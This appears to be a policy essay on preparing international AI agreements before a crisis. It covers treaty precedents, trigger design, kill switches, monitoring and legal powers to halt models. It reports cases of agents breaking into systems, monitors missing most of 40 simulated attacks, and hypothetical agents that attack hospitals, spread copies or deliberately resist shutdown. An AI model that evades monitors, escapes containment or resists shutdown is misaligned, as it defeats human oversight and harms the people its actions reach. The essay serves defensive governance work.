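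The guidelines failed as an emergency response. Soviet experts had helped write them, but the Soviet government stayed silent when it mattered. They served rather well as a basis for post-crisis rules, though those rules were limited. The Austrian expert called the compromise "somewhat disappointing". The GAO auditors point out that neither convention deals with how to run a reactor safely or prevent an accident, and states did not adopt a general convention on nuclear safety until 1994. A duty to report an accident burdens a government much less than a duty to change its reactors. Still, the notification system has lasted, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including a few international organisations.

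Chernobyl only partly fits the conditions from the financial crisis. The harm was unequal, with the Soviet Union suffering most and the United States very little. There was also an obvious culprit, and Wilkinson and colleagues say the chance to blame someone helped prevent cooperation over COVID-19. One difference may be that the facts were not disputed for long. Soviet experts described the accident at a review meeting in Vienna that August, and the IAEA conference thanked them for it.

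The agency's presence wasn't enough by itself. The results also depended on what had happened and which agreements were still missing. The agency already existed in 1979, when the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, but the accident released little radiation and harmed no neighbouring country, and no treaty followed. The agency was larger and more experienced in 2011, when the Fukushima disaster in Japan led to a non-binding action plan, but by then the basic treaties were already in place.

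### A draft without a crisis

For an agreement that waited on a shelf until its moment came, Wilkinson and colleagues turn to the Kigali Amendment of 2016. It commits countries to cut their use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. They write that a fully drafted, American-led text was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it, and that this led to a faster agreement on protecting the ozone layer. (HFCs in fact do little to the ozone layer. Industry adopted them to replace gases that destroy it, and the amendment matters because HFCs warm the climate.)

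The first half of the claim is correct. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed their own later that year. The second half is harder to support. The parties agreed on an amendment in October 2016, seven years after the first drafts. For much of that time, China, India and others resisted even formal negotiations. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to work together on HFCs in 2013, and in November 2015 the parties decided to negotiate an amendment the following year. By then India, the European Union and a group of Pacific islands had offered rival texts.

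The last stage took less than a year from the decision to negotiate, and years of work on drafts may well have helped. But diplomats had argued over the draft at one meeting after another, so it was hardly a plan kept unused until it was needed. The final agreement gave different groups of countries different timetables. Most developing countries froze their use of HFCs from 2024, while India and several others had until 2028.

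Several other things could explain the quick finish. The amendment changed the Montreal Protocol, which already had nearly thirty years of practice, regular meetings and a fund to help poorer countries comply. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves credit informal talks, where delegates could try out ideas without committing their governments. They cite only the UN Environment Programme's general introduction to the protocol for the claim about speed, and they don't compare the amendment with a similar agreement that lacked an early draft.

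Kigali didn't follow a sudden crisis either. Climate change was a serious problem throughout, but no disaster in 2015 or 2016 suddenly made HFCs urgent, so Kigali is a poor precedent for adopting a text in an emergency. It fits better with Leicht's view that interests can shift without a catastrophe and that useful proposals should be ready when they do.

### High scores and high death rates

Case studies make it easy to choose examples that fit. The pandemic allowed researchers to compare many countries, because the Global Health Security Index had already scored the preparations of 195 of them out of 100. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the index in October 2019. The United States came first with 83.5, Britain second with 77.9 and New Zealand 35th with 54.

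By the end of 2021, the United States had recorded more than 800,000 COVID-19 deaths, or over 2,400 per million people. New Zealand had recorded about 50, or roughly 10 per million. This comparison is too small to prove much, but *Rethinking pandemic preparation* (Aitken et al., 2020), an early study of more countries, also found that those with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index tended to report a heavier burden of disease.

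*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a larger study in *The Lancet* by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, covered 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. The researchers estimated how many people were infected, including undetected cases, and what share of them died, adjusting for differences such as age. They found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either outcome. Trust was a better predictor. If the associations were causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in government would have cut infections worldwide by 12.9 per cent, and doing the same for people's trust in one another would have cut them by 40.3 per cent.

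The finding may not mean that trust itself improves outcomes, because trusting societies differ from others in many ways, and a survey of trust may partly measure how well a country already works. Still, it fits Wilkinson and colleagues' account of COVID-19, in which low trust made people resist emergency measures.

In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*, Ledesma and colleagues (2023) disputed the bleak reading of the index. Using estimates of excess deaths in 183 countries and adjusting for age, they found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality. They used excess deaths because a country with good laboratories and honest records reports more of its deaths, so it looks worse than one that misses them. They adjusted for age because highly rated countries tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was much more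 dangerous for older people.

These are good objections to the early comparisons. They are less decisive against the *Lancet* study, which also corrected for age and undetected cases. Some of the researchers who wrote the rebuttal had worked on the index. Their result could still be right, but it would be more convincing if researchers with no stake in the index had obtained it. For now, preparedness as the index measures it seems to have had somewhere between no detectable benefit and a moderate one, rather than the large, obvious benefit one might have expected in 2019.

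A low correlation also doesn't prove that preparation is useless, because the index mostly measured what a country could do. A country could earn points for a laboratory network or a response plan even if its president would later ignore the laboratories' findings or the plan was for the wrong disease (Britain's was for influenza).

The International Health Regulations are a more direct example of preparation that governments had but didn't use. The 2005 version, which WHO's members adopted after an outbreak of SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease, binds 196 states. A government that restricts international traffic more heavily than WHO recommends must have scientific grounds, and must report the restriction and its reasons to WHO within 48 hours. When WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency on January 30, 2020, it advised against restrictions on travel and trade. Dozens of governments imposed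 them within weeks, and many didn't report them.

WHO's advice was not binding, so closing a border did not automatically breach the regulations, but failing to explain and report the closure did. Governments that ignored the advice were sometimes right. New Zealand's early success depended on closing its borders to most foreigners in March 2020. The regulations had a legal text, nearly universal membership and an institution to run them, but frightened governments still did not wait for one another.

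### How much can a handful of cases prove?

Wilkinson and colleagues say their chapter is not a "comprehensive crisis audit", which is fair. They chose three crises for their variety and studied them through documents and interviews. That is a sensible way to find ideas about what matters in a crisis, but not to test them. Four factors, each present or absent, can combine in 2⁴ = 16 ways. Three cases can show at most three of these combinations, and adding Chernobyl and Kigali raises the maximum to five. If everything went well in one crisis and badly in another, nobody can tell which of the four factors made the difference.

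Hindsight makes this worse. Wilkinson and colleagues explain the failure over COVID-19 partly by WHO's lack of enforcement powers. But they count the IAEA among the reasons for success after Chernobyl, even though it couldn't force Moscow to report an accident in 1986. If governments had written a strong pandemic treaty in 2021, it would have been easy to describe WHO as a respected technical body with seventy years of experience. Avoiding this bias requires rating institutions before the outcome of the crisis is known. The Global Health Security Index did that, and its results are the least encouraging of all.

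There's also no record of the plans that nobody used. Wilkinson and colleagues write that drafts "sit patiently in government offices worldwide", but neither they nor anyone else seems to have counted them. A researcher who studies only the successes can't tell whether drafts help. Suppose 10 crises led to lasting international rules, and a draft had existed in 8 of them, while another 40 crises led to nothing, and a draft had existed in 32 of those. Crises with a draft would then have led to rules 8 times in 40, and crises without one 2 times in 10. Both rates are 20 per cent, so the drafts would have made no difference.

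The numbers are invented, but the nuclear case provides a little of the missing evidence. The model agreements of 1967 led to no worldwide treaty for nineteen years, and the American proposal of 1981 made no progress at first. Both would be forgotten as failures if the reactor at Chernobyl hadn't exploded.

Some conclusions hold despite these problems because they don't depend on counting cases. We can trace a phrase from the 1985 guidelines into a 1986 treaty, along with the people who carried it there. This shows that an existing text can become binding law within months of a disaster, defects included, but not how often that happens. The financial reforms are evidence that strong institutions can also write large bodies of rules without a finished text to start from, if they have a few years. Together, these cases are stronger evidence for investing in institutions than for investing in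 drafts.

This is a problem for AI because no AI body has all the advantages the IAEA had in 1986. The IAEA was then almost thirty years old, had both superpowers as members, and employed people who could draft a treaty. A government that had a finished AI agreement ready when a disaster happened would still need an institution to take it to, and creating one could take longer than writing the agreement.

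The evidence on emergency response supports spending on practice. The British health department's cyber plan failed partly because nobody had practised it locally, and a government can fix that before a crisis and without a treaty. Moscow's silence about Chernobyl in 1986 and the border closures of 2020 were political decisions, and practice would probably have changed them much less.

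## How would an agreement drafted before a crisis work?

A ready-made agreement, which Wilkinson and colleagues call "off-the-shelf", is one that governments draft or negotiate in advance and can adopt or activate when a crisis comes. Experts wrote the 1985 nuclear guidelines for neighbouring countries to use straight away, but governments turned them into treaties only after Chernobyl. Nobody has yet used a ready-made agreement for AI, so the example here is hypothetical. Suppose twelve governments fear that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) will break into hospitals and power grids abroad, and they want an agreement ready if that happens.

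### From first talks to a text

The governments would probably begin with informal talks like those on the Kigali Amendment. They would have to discuss, for example, whether a country is responsible when an agent built by a local company attacks without being told to. The Chatham House paper suggests the UN's Global Dialogue on AI as one place for these talks. Someone would then write a "zero draft", a first full text for the others to argue over.

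The paper sets three requirements for a text of this kind:

1. Its core must be fixed. States have to agree on its scope, the main duties, the wording, how to carry it out and, in general terms, how to handle compliance.
2. It must be adaptable. Governments should be able to choose the modules that suit the crisis and amend them later.
3. The people implementing it must be ready to use enforcement mechanisms that already exist, with or without new ones.

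In the hypothetical agreement, the core would define an attack and require each government to name a contact and warn the others. Separate modules would cover hospitals, power grids and banks. If agents attacked hospitals, the governments could activate the hospital module even if they were still negotiating the one on banks.

International law already has a form for such an agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes "framework conventions", in which states first agree on broad duties and later specify them in separate protocols, as with the UN climate convention. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, two legal scholars whose work it reviews, advise listing the likely protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating them, so that the convention doesn't stay too vague. To prepare for a crisis,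 governments would also need to draft the protocols in advance, because a list of titles would save very little time.

Some modules don't need a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks that involve AI.

Leicht wants something smaller than a framework with modules. He thinks most current proposals assume a long period of institution-building, which leaders at an emergency summit won't have. They need a narrow fix that still works if only some countries join or if they choose a weaker method of enforcement. He admits that such a text will be "incompletely theorised" and that many experts will complain that it misses the danger they fear most. His best precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one risk from one country and had American, Chinese and Russian support. (It didn't last, as he also points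 out.)

For the twelve governments, Leicht's version might be a single page on which each promises to cut off an attacking agent within six hours of a credible request. It would need no new agency or general definition of AI. A module in a larger agreement can be just as short and still fail at the summit if it relies on definitions or contacts in a core text that the leaders have rejected. A drafter can check for this by reading the module without the rest of the agreement to see whether it still makes sense.

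### A draft, a signature or a standing duty

How much a ready-made agreement helps on the day depends on how far governments have already committed themselves.

Governments may have only a draft when the crisis comes. Scher and colleagues have drafted one agreement, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains another, which would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. A draft binds nobody, so governments would still have to negotiate over it, sign it and usually ratify it at home during the crisis.

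Or they may have signed a treaty that has not yet entered into force, typically because too few states have ratified it. The text is agreed, but the main duties haven't started. A crisis might persuade the missing states to ratify, but this can take a very long time. States began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and it still isn't in force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it haven't done so.

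The Chatham House paper leans towards this second form. It recommends separating consensus on a text from formal agreement to it, and leaving "complex questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty limitations" to the later phase of approval and entry into force. This would make the early talks easier, but governments fight hardest over these questions, so a text that leaves them open is much less ready than it looks. The advice also fits badly with the paper's first requirement, that states settle at least the outline of compliance at the start.

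Finally, a treaty can already be in force but include duties that begin only when a trigger (a condition fixed in advance) is met. Under the North Atlantic Treaty, in force since 1949, an armed attack on one member triggers the others' duty to help. Members don't have to sign anything new when an attack happens, although each still decides what help it considers necessary.

This last form is the fastest in a crisis and the hardest to get. Governments have to ratify it beforehand, so it is a proactive agreement, and the earlier doubts about whether the United States and China would sign one apply fully. Its advantage over an ordinary treaty is that the most burdensome obligations may never take effect, and a government may be more willing to promise to stop a dangerous activity later than to give up a profitable one now.

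### Red lines and if-then commitments

A red line is a limit that the parties agree nobody should cross. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to write red lines into their ready-made agreements, so that crossing one activates a particular protocol instead of only drawing disapproval. For instance, if an AI system helped someone design a biological weapon, the parties would have to report the threat to one another.

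An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated condition is met. AI companies' safety policies contain many of these, usually requiring stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability. A commitment can also loosen requirements. Mengesha notes, for example, that Anthropic allows for lowering its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them.

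The drafters also have to choose what would trigger the agreement. One option is harm, such as a number of deaths or hospitals disabled, which is fairly easy to verify but comes late. Another is conduct, such as training a model above a certain size. A third is a model's abilities, which might give the earliest warning but are hard to interpret. The researcher Luca Righetti, in work that Scholefield and colleagues review, argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. He suggests designing tests whose results would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

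### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In an essay for TIME after the American election of November 2024, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed a treaty built around an if-then commitment. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would promise to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders if AI came too close to escaping human control. The Observatory credits the idea of if-then commitments to a policy paper in *Science* by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others.

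Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Observatory, turned this into a list of provisions. The treaty would work roughly as follows:

- **Threshold.** AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced AI systems, set a limit on the computing used to train a model. Models above it come under the treaty, whether civilian or military. The institutes can revise the limit.
- **Inspection.** The institutes test these models at intervals during development, with some access to their inner workings. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and management.
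- **Pause.** If the institutes decide that a model poses an unacceptable risk, through loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, the state where it is being developed must make sure that work on it stops.
- **Checking.** Cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computing they use. Governments track AI chips and inspect data centres, possibly through an international body.

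Only the pause would wait for a trigger, while inspections would start as soon as the treaty entered into force. Both great powers have most reason to refuse the inspections. If a Chinese government won't let foreigners examine its models today, making the pause conditional would give it little more reason to sign. Scholefield and colleagues accept that public and official views of the risk may have to change first, and that people may respond only to concrete harm.

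The proposal also leaves it unclear who bears the burden of proof. Institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But the next sentence requires a pause if institutes "determine" that it does, which puts the burden on them. If nobody understands a model well enough to judge, the developer would have to stop under the first rule but could continue under the second. Advanced models will often be in this position, so the choice between the two rules matters more than most of the other provisions.

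The TIME essay suggests that developers could build more general AI if they showed that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 per cent a year, which it gives as the accepted level for nuclear reactors. (Scholefield and colleagues cite an American goal of less than 0.01 per cent a year for damage to a reactor's core, which is five times higher.) To establish a risk that low, one chance in 50,000, with 95 per cent confidence from observation alone, researchers would need about 150,000 years of operation without a failure, for example 150,000 similar systems running for a year. Reactor engineers avoid this problem by calculating the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but nobody has a comparable list of parts for an AI model. The British institute has said that its tests cannot currently certify a system as safe.

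The treaty would also have to settle whose institute decides. A government may let only its own institute examine its most secret models, so each country would have to accept the others' findings. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, but several bodies together did similar work. The treaty would need a rule for what happens when an American institute clears an American model and the Chinese experts don't believe the finding.

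### How often would a trigger be wrong?

Even a fairly accurate trigger can produce mostly false alarms if the events it is meant to detect are rare. In an invented example, companies and governments report 200 AI incidents a year, of which 2 are grave. The trigger catches 90 per cent of the grave incidents and wrongly fires on 5 per cent of the others.

It therefore catches an average of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 grave incidents a year and raises 198 × 0.05 = 9.9 false alarms. About 15 per cent of its alarms (1.8 ÷ 11.7) are real. If each alarm obliged governments to shut down an AI model, they would do so without good reason about ten times a year, and I doubt many would accept that for long.

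 A missed incident is costly too, and as Mengesha points out, false alarms damage trust in the rules and create pressure to relax them.

Splitting the response into two stages helps a good deal. In the first stage, an alarm only obliges the affected government to notify the others and share what it knows. Experts from several countries then examine the incident for, say, two days, and governments restrict the model only if the experts confirm the danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the experts confirm 90 per cent of the grave incidents that reach them and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the rest:

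| Average per year | Grave | Not grave | Share that are grave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 2 | 198 | 1% |
| Stage one: notification | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
| Stage two: restriction | 1.6 | 0.5 | 77% |

Governments would now exchange about twelve warnings a year, which is a small burden, and impose about two restrictions, most of them justified. But restrictions would come two days later, and about 0.4 grave incidents a year would escape restriction, compared with 0.2 if every alarm led to a restriction.

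The gain also depends on the experts making different mistakes from the trigger. If both rely on the same company report, a misleading report will lead both to the wrong result. The trigger's accuracy also depends on how many incidents are grave. If 20 of the 200 incidents were grave, the first alarm alone would be right two times in three, with no change to its design. The parties should review the trigger regularly because this share can change.

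### Enforcing, amending and leaving

Once a trigger fires, somebody has to make the parties act. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) considers a scenario in which NATO members and China have signed a cap on training. In the best case, the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can directly stop a party that cheats. Finke plans for the worse case, in which they can't, and a government complies mainly to protect its reputation. Reputation gives a government little reason to comply if it thinks it is about to win the AI race.

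The Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* warns that even states that negotiate sincerely after an AI crisis might struggle to enforce early promises to share AI's benefits. The Chatham House paper recommends using existing bodies, which saves time but gives those bodies no new powers.

Procedures for amending an agreement have to trade speed against the consent of its members. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet at least once a year in Geneva to review their limit on computing, while other researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues want such limits revised every couple of months. Scher and colleagues give control of their agreement to an executive council that begins with only the United States and China, because two governments can change a rule faster than a hundred can, but the other members would have to accept its decisions.

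A party may also want to leave, or all of them may decide that the danger has passed. Finke looked at the main treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval power, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for safely resuming development. A government could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, to give signatories time to respond if an outsider started building one.

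A long notice period also makes it harder for a government to leave a treaty just before its trigger fires. A government that expects the trigger to fire in three months could escape its duties if the treaty required one month's notice, but not if it required more than three.

### Is it easier to bargain early?

The philosopher John Rawls argued that people would choose fair rules if they didn't know what place in society they would occupy. Similar reasoning can support negotiating before a crisis, when a government doesn't know whether AI agents will attack its own hospitals or its neighbour's and so has reason to accept rules that treat victims well. The Chatham House paper makes the related point that in calmer conditions governments are under less pressure to commit money or settle the most contentious issues.

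But governments do know some of what matters. The US government doesn't know who the victims will be, but it knows that American companies build many of the leading models and would bear much of the cost of any restriction. So the argument is fairly strong for a promise of mutual help, which any country might need, and rather weak for a promise to shut models down.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon gives a reason why a serious agreement might be harder to reach. In his account, states first bargain over the terms of a deal, then enforce it by repeatedly deciding whether to cooperate or cheat. Earlier theorists had stressed that states have more to lose by cheating when they expect to deal with one another for a long time. Fearon accepts this, but adds that a longer future also makes good terms more valuable, so each state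 has more reason to hold out for them.

In an invented example, an agreement is worth 10 a year to a state. If the state holds out for a year, it loses that 10 but has an even chance of winning better terms, worth an extra 2 in every year of the agreement. If the agreement will last 5 years, the better terms would add 10 in total, so an even chance of getting them is worth 5. That is less than the state loses by waiting, so it should sign now. If the agreement will last 20 years, the same chance is worth 20, and the state should hold out. If its rival reasons the same way, neither signs. Fearon finds some support for this in trade and arms-control negotiations, where long and damaging standoffs have been common.

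The problem is probably worse for an agreement that lies dormant until a crisis. Before the crisis, a year's delay seems to do almost no harm, so even slightly better terms are worth waiting for and negotiations are harder to finish. After a crisis, delay is harmful and states have a reason to compromise, but talking is harder because they know by then who was hurt and whom they blame.

Finke's fixed period would reduce the incentive to hold out for better terms, because the parties would be bargaining over a few years rather than decades. It would also make cheating more tempting near the end, and AI companies could spend the final year preparing to race. Neither effect should be large for a narrow promise to report incidents, where no state gains much from better terms.

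### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The climate experiments that Mengesha uses to support a registry also test whether fear can hold an agreement together. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that fear almost always did when players knew how much they had to contribute to avert catastrophe, even if they didn't know how bad the catastrophe would be. Cooperation collapsed only when they didn't know how much was needed.

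A simpler, invented game shows why. Ten states must together pay 100 to avoid a disaster that would cost each of them 50. If the other nine have each paid 10, the last state should pay the remaining 10 to save itself 50. It should also pay if the disaster is equally likely to cost it 20 or 80, because the average is still 50.

If the amount needed is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 150, a state that keeps back 10 raises the chance of disaster by only 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 5. It saves more than it expects to lose, so it contributes less. The other states make the same calculation, and the total falls until disaster is certain. If the range is only 90 to 110, keeping back 10 raises the chance of disaster by up to 50 points, an expected loss of up to 25, and the states can sustain cooperation. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate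 Tipping Points* reports a later experiment in which Barrett and Dannenberg found the same kind of dividing line, with cooperation succeeding when uncertainty was small and failing when it was large.

Players in a laboratory aren't governments, and they know the range in which the threshold for catastrophe lies, which nobody knows for AI. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulating models at anything from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a 10,000-fold range. If a treaty adopted one of these numbers, everyone would know the rule, but each government could still suspect that the real danger began much higher and that a little cheating was safe. A reliable penalty for breaches would help, because governments would know the threshold for the penalty even if they didn't know the threshold for catastrophe.

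Better warning would also help. Climate researchers have suggested using early signs of an approaching threshold, as *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes, and tests by AI safety institutes might provide similar warning. A crisis that people survived might too, since it would show that at least one kind of system was already dangerous. Drafters can prepare for such a crisis by settling in advance who will set the limit and how quickly, and by making the limit easy to change.

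## What tools and legal powers must exist before a crisis?

A government may promise to cut off an attacking AI agent within six hours of a credible request and then find that it can't. Suppose a small British security firm licenses a model from an American developer and builds an agent that tests its clients' defences. The firm runs the agent on computers rented from three cloud companies, in Virginia, Ireland and Singapore. One Friday evening the agent starts breaking into hospitals that aren't clients, without being told to. Somebody has to notice, confirm what is happening, order a halt and carry it out.

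### Noticing and confirming

Whoever runs a model can usually see best what it is doing. OpenAI changed its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI system now reads the reasoning that agents write down as they work and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its team more than a day before the break-in. But the company designed it after studying that attack, and the next one may look different.

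Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks in every trial, 12 in only some trials, and 20 in none.

Neither company's monitoring would necessarily cover the British firm's agent, which runs on machines that the model's developer doesn't control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which the firm's own monitoring also shows nothing wrong for weeks. Chatham House suggests that, as a stopgap, outsiders watch AI systems through their public interfaces, much as financial regulators watch markets for unusual patterns. This could work for a chatbot, but a private agent has no public interface. The hospitals will probably be the first to notice something wrong, and they will see only a break-in.

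The legal deadlines for reporting incidents are too long to help here. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and from January 2027 New York will give them 72 hours. The European Union's voluntary code allows two days when an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. A proposed US federal deadline would be seven days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, an opinion piece from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. These rules help regulators learn from incidents, but a developer could obey any of them and still report after the six hours had passed.

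Once the hospitals call for help, forensic investigators have to trace the attack. They compare the hospitals' records with the cloud companies' records, identify the rented machines, and try to establish whether a person is directing the agent. If so, the police have a suspect, and a court can order that person to stop. But the records are in three countries, and a British investigator can't simply demand them from a company in Singapore.

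Chatham House recommends rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied countries, who would diagnose the threat and help to contain it. The World Health Organization sends similar teams to disease outbreaks, and many countries have them for cyber attacks. Chatham House would base the AI teams in the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members already test models together. Allies can also agree on a culprit, as Britain and the EU did when they jointly blamed Russia for a cyber threat in December 2024. But allies can delay a public accusation until they are all satisfied with the evidence, and a response team can't wait that long.

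### Switching it off

If the firm can be reached, it may itself be able to stop the agent. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, already sells one such tool, for example. Its "Agent Kill Switch" can halt one request, one agent or a customer's whole account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs for its work. But a product like this can only block credentials it has on record, and an agent that has broken into hospitals may have acquired others.

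Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder of six steps. The first is detection, and the second is disconnecting the agent or revoking its credentials. The developer can then shut down the model, but this doesn't affect copies on other people's machines. The data centre's operator can switch off those machines, if anyone can reach the operator and persuade it. Failing that, the authorities can try to compel internet companies to cut the connection and, as a last step, try to have the electricity cut off.

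In this case three operators have to act. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping its machines within six hours. All three would then succeed about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³), and in more than one emergency in four the agent would still be running somewhere at the deadline. Cloud companies should therefore agree on contacts and practise together, because a single unprepared company can undo the work of the others.

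Cutting a data centre's electricity is a poor last resort. Colgan and colleagues point out that on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Cutting power also disrupts every other customer that uses the data centre, which might include a hospital. Their analysis covers only the United States and assumes that the agent can't quickly set itself up somewhere else. If it can, even a prompt power cut will probably fail.

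Some responses can start automatically. Chatham House uses "circuit breaker" for a safeguard that activates when a model's output meets a set condition, such as solving the main problem that was stopping someone from carrying out a chemical attack. A "kill switch" pauses or shuts down the whole system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses "circuit breaker" more broadly, for any automatic measure designed for a quick reset, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market crashes. For example, a cloud company could automatically isolate a rented machine that suddenly began contacting thousands of unfamiliar networks.

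Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, which ends once someone disconnects the systems causing it from each other. If an AI system is deliberately resisting, he recommends a planned series of increasingly strong measures that people authorise one at a time, because the system will adapt to each. Responders may not know at first which kind of incident they face, so it makes sense to isolate the machines automatically and let people choose the next step. A short interruption does little harm if the alarm is false.

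He also argues that governments and companies could introduce circuit breakers now with little political difficulty. That seems right for a switch inside one company. But his list for more serious accidents includes splitting up national networks and international shutdowns, which would be politically difficult for any government.

Gruetzemacher separates containment, such as stopping the agent, from "threat neutralization", which means removing the danger before anyone relaxes the containment. The cloud companies would have to find the remaining copies of the agent and cancel its access before they let the firm back onto the machines, because restoring service could otherwise restart the emergency.

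Controls built into chips might work on machines whose operators refuse to help. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that would need a valid operating licence to run and would stop when it lapsed. How quickly a chip could be stopped depends on how long each licence lasts. With 30-day licences and no way to cancel them early, it could take a month. Six-hour licences would be fast enough to keep the promise to the hospitals, but a fault at the licensing office could also stop every legitimate user within six hours.

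Versions of this technology exist, but according to Axios, the think tank says they need better protection against tampering and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate. Changing future chips also would not affect those already in use.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "Off Switch". It would include the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, ready for when governments have the will to use it. They argue that even people who see no need for a halt now should want the option. The argument is good but incomplete, because a government that fears its rival would use the switch has a reason not to help build it.

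How long these tools take to build varies a great deal. OpenAI introduced its new monitoring rule within about two months of the July break-in. A Chinese standards committee needed nine months to turn a draft guide on AI emergencies into a final one. Going by cases like these, rough estimates are:

| Tool | Still missing in late 2026 | Probable time to build |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Reliable detection, and coverage of models that other firms run | Months for a basic system, unknown for a reliable one |
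| Forensics and rapid-response teams | Staff on call with quick access to records abroad | About a year among allies, longer with rivals |
| Shutdown procedures | Shared contacts and drills among cloud companies | Months |
| Circuit breakers | Agreed conditions for tripping them | Months in one company, a year or more across the industry |
| Chip-based controls | Protection against tampering, international coordination and replacement of older chips | Several years |

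### When anyone can download the model

All these methods work best when there are few copies of a model and someone knows where they are. If the American developer had published the model's weights, thousands of people might have copies. The developer could take down its own download page and fix the next version, but the old copies would work as before. The cloud companies could still stop the British firm's agent, but anyone else with the weights could start another.

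Private machines are especially hard to reach. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that a remote shutdown requires access to the device and an owner who doesn't disable the mechanism. Cloud companies and chip controls could still restrict some users, because large models need powerful hardware. But running a model takes far less computing than training it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that the sites able to run a system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those able to produce it.

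Once a developer publishes a model's weights, governments can prosecute people who misuse the model and protect their likely targets, but they can't recall it. The most important decision is therefore whether to publish the weights at all. Barnett and Scher expect developers to release highly capable models openly if governments keep regulating lightly, and think this would greatly increase the danger from malicious users.

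Gruetzemacher's work on resilience is useful because it doesn't depend on finding every copy of an AI system. He wants engineers to make infrastructure harder for such a system to take over, for example by giving people a physical way to shut down energy equipment quickly. He also wants better reserves of food, medicine and power, partly so that leaders can order a drastic shutdown if needed without causing a second disaster.

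### Who may give the order?

In June 2026 the US government used an existing power to halt AI models. According to Mondaq, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos and Fable models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the block as temporary.

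The order worked, but it was an export control, a rule about who may receive a technology, and it applied to a company that could switch off its own models. The British firm's agent, by contrast, is on other companies' computers. Colgan and colleagues find that if those companies refuse to help, the realistic option in the United States is to go to court, and that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly.

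The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress on July 23, would create a more direct power. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists the triggers, which include a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The second trigger would apply only after that harm had occurred.

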